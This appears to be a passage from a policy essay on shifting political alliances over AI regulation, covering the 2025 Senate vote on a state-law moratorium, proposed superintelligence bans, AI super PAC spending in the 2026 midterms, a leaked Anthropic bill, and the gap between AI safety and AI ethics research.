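The largest alliance in the record formed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed a version of it. Accelerationists in industry and government had wanted the moratorium because fifty sets of rules are a burden and California's would be among the strictest.

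The senators who led the vote to strike the AI moratorium said little about losing control of AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, and hoped for a national framework that would speed up American leadership in AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about privacy and children's safety online. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) adds that Republican opponents mentioned jobs and the rights of state governments. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

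The 99 votes against the moratorium overstate the agreement behind them. A day earlier, Blackburn had accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, that would have cut it to five years and exempted certain laws. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), an update from the privacy group EPIC, says that she was leading the opposition by the end of that day. Cruz then voted against his own plan because he had accepted defeat, as Brodkin (2025) reports in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The real majority was therefore smaller than 99, and for a while it looked as though the moratorium's opponents might not have a majority at all.

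Safety advocates got what they wanted, but mostly because of other people's arguments. A governor who wanted to protect musicians from voice cloning and a researcher who feared extinction could both oppose the moratorium, because removing it settled only who could make rules and didn't require them to agree on any. A coalition that can block a measure without agreeing on rules may have trouble passing any of its own.

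### Who wants a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

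These people agree on a policy, but some of them agree on almost nothing else. Bannon doesn't have to accept MIRI's argument about machine goals to want superintelligence stopped. The statement also leaves out the hardest question, which is who would enforce the ban. An American nationalist seems unlikely to welcome the foreign inspectors that MIRI's worldwide ban would probably need, so this alliance might not last once a treaty has to be drafted.

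Eleven months later, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Many conservative opponents of AI would find it difficult to support a new federal department. By November, Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

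The narrower version has a better chance of attracting other supporters. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that runaway self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. That falls well short of supporting a ban, but people who think self-improvement won't work would lose little from one unless it also restricted ordinary uses of AI in research. Avoiding that would be hard, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

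Clark reports a statement in which about 1,337 employees at AI companies asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. Their request follows from the race argument, because only a government could make every company slow down together. This shared premise leads them to support oversight, but they were already worried, and the Tech Right draws the opposite conclusion from it.

### Rival money in the midterms

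The companies that believe most strongly in AI's importance paid for opposing campaigns in the elections of November 2026, so their common beliefs weren't enough to produce an alliance. Stan (2026) describes the two networks behind these campaigns in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. (A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't give it to candidates.) Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, much as the moratorium would have done. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

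Three years after Altman and Amodei signed the same statement on extinction, OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposing political networks. Coalition theory would predict this, because they disagreed about what the law should require. The split did not follow party lines, since each network had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Their biggest fight was the June primary for a Democratic House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally.

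In November, groups linked to Leading the Future also lost the competitive race on which they had spent the most, backing Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

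Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own record was mixed. Its network had spent $960,000 to help a Republican win an Alabama primary, and he lost in November. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so the national mood probably explains much of this. By White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but this combines two industries with different aims. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives some of the credit for Democratic victories to anger over data centres. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI groups were already changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties.

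Some of the alliances on the winning side were again ones of convenience. In a Colorado House race, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. During the primary, a group that mainly wants AI regulation and is funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had spent $977,000 to help his Democratic challenger. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. Anthropic, a cryptocurrency investor and a workers' group were all pushing for AI rules, but they would probably disagree about what those rules should be.

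Party loyalty could still divide them. In Kansas a conservative group bought an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The candidate it supported lost, so the message may not have worked. But once voters associate a policy with Sanders, Republicans who agree with it have a reason to keep quiet.

### The price of a compromise

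In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes the bill's terms. People who evaluate models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also override some state laws.

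Each of these terms addresses an accelerationist objection. Leaving evaluators unlicensed limits the power of officials, the court makes it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes, and a national rule replaces the state laws that start-ups complain about. Anthropic may also have wanted some of these terms for itself, since it had quarrelled with the administration in February. Safety advocates protested that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

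The clause on state laws was a major concession, because states' freedom to regulate was the one thing that had united governors, attorneys general, privacy groups and safety advocates the year before. The clause would also make a weak compromise hard to correct. If Congress passed a modest transparency law and stopped the states from going further, no state could try something stricter for others to learn from. That strengthens Stix and Maas's second warning, that a quick deal can cut short a better argument.

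President Trump's language changed over the same months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he announced an AI task force. By early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

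Counting him as a new member of the safety coalition would be a mistake. The task force came before the election, so the results can't fully explain the change, but a voter backlash and a summer of AI incidents had given him reasons to sound more careful. Nothing suggests he had come to share MIRI's beliefs about superintelligence. "Guardrails" could mean a published safety plan or a worldwide ban, so people can agree on the word without agreeing on a policy. Safety advocates who welcomed it would still have to ask him which measure in the table he would sign.

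### Who gets left out

Even a successful alliance between accelerationists and safety advocates would face objections from Gebru, AlgorithmWatch and many AI ethics researchers, who reject what the two camps have in common and think talk of superintelligence already gets too much attention. If Ball and Kokotajlo, or Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, negotiate the rules between them, those rules will probably deal with catastrophe and competition. A published plan to prevent pandemics would not help someone who is wrongly refused a loan by a faulty system. SB 53 has this gap because its safety plans concern catastrophic risks.

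Co-authorship data show few working ties between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among more than 100,000 from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

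Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and conclude that contact depends on a handful of people. But the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the ordinary shape of academic networks, in which a few people write papers with many others. They also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, which makes the divide look narrower.

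*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on what they said about the other field, and labeled 95.4% of them as disengagement. Of the rest, 72 papers acknowledged the other field while working separately, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper that never mentions the other field gets the same label. Someone who measures bias in a hiring tool has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence that researchers in the two fields work separately than that they are hostile to each other.

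The two studies show that safety researchers who negotiate with accelerationists will mostly lack colleagues who could tell them what the agreement leaves out, so they would have to invite such people deliberately. Neither study includes accelerationists or measures political alliances, and people who never write a paper together can still sign the same letter.

There are practical reasons for a broader alliance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so the least demanding measures in the table could serve both. For example, a law that makes companies publish safety plans could also make them publish tests for discrimination. An alliance limited to people who expect superintelligence would also lose most of the Senate majority of 2025 and the local majorities of 2026, which consisted mostly of people worried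 about present harms.

Widening the alliance also has drawbacks. Some ethics researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that remote dangers draw money and effort away from present harms. These researchers might reasonably refuse to support a law written around extinction. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to build into a system. Every duty added to a bill also gives accelerationists another reason to oppose it.

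Limits on surveillance might be the most promising basis for an alliance among all three groups. Stix and Maas suggest rules against using AI to shape what people see and believe without their knowledge. Such rules matter to critics of corporate surveillance and to people who fear that one generation could lock in its values forever. Accelerationists who fear tyranny more than AI ought to want them too. But Sacks advised the administration that blacklisted Anthropic, partly over the company's red line against mass surveillance.
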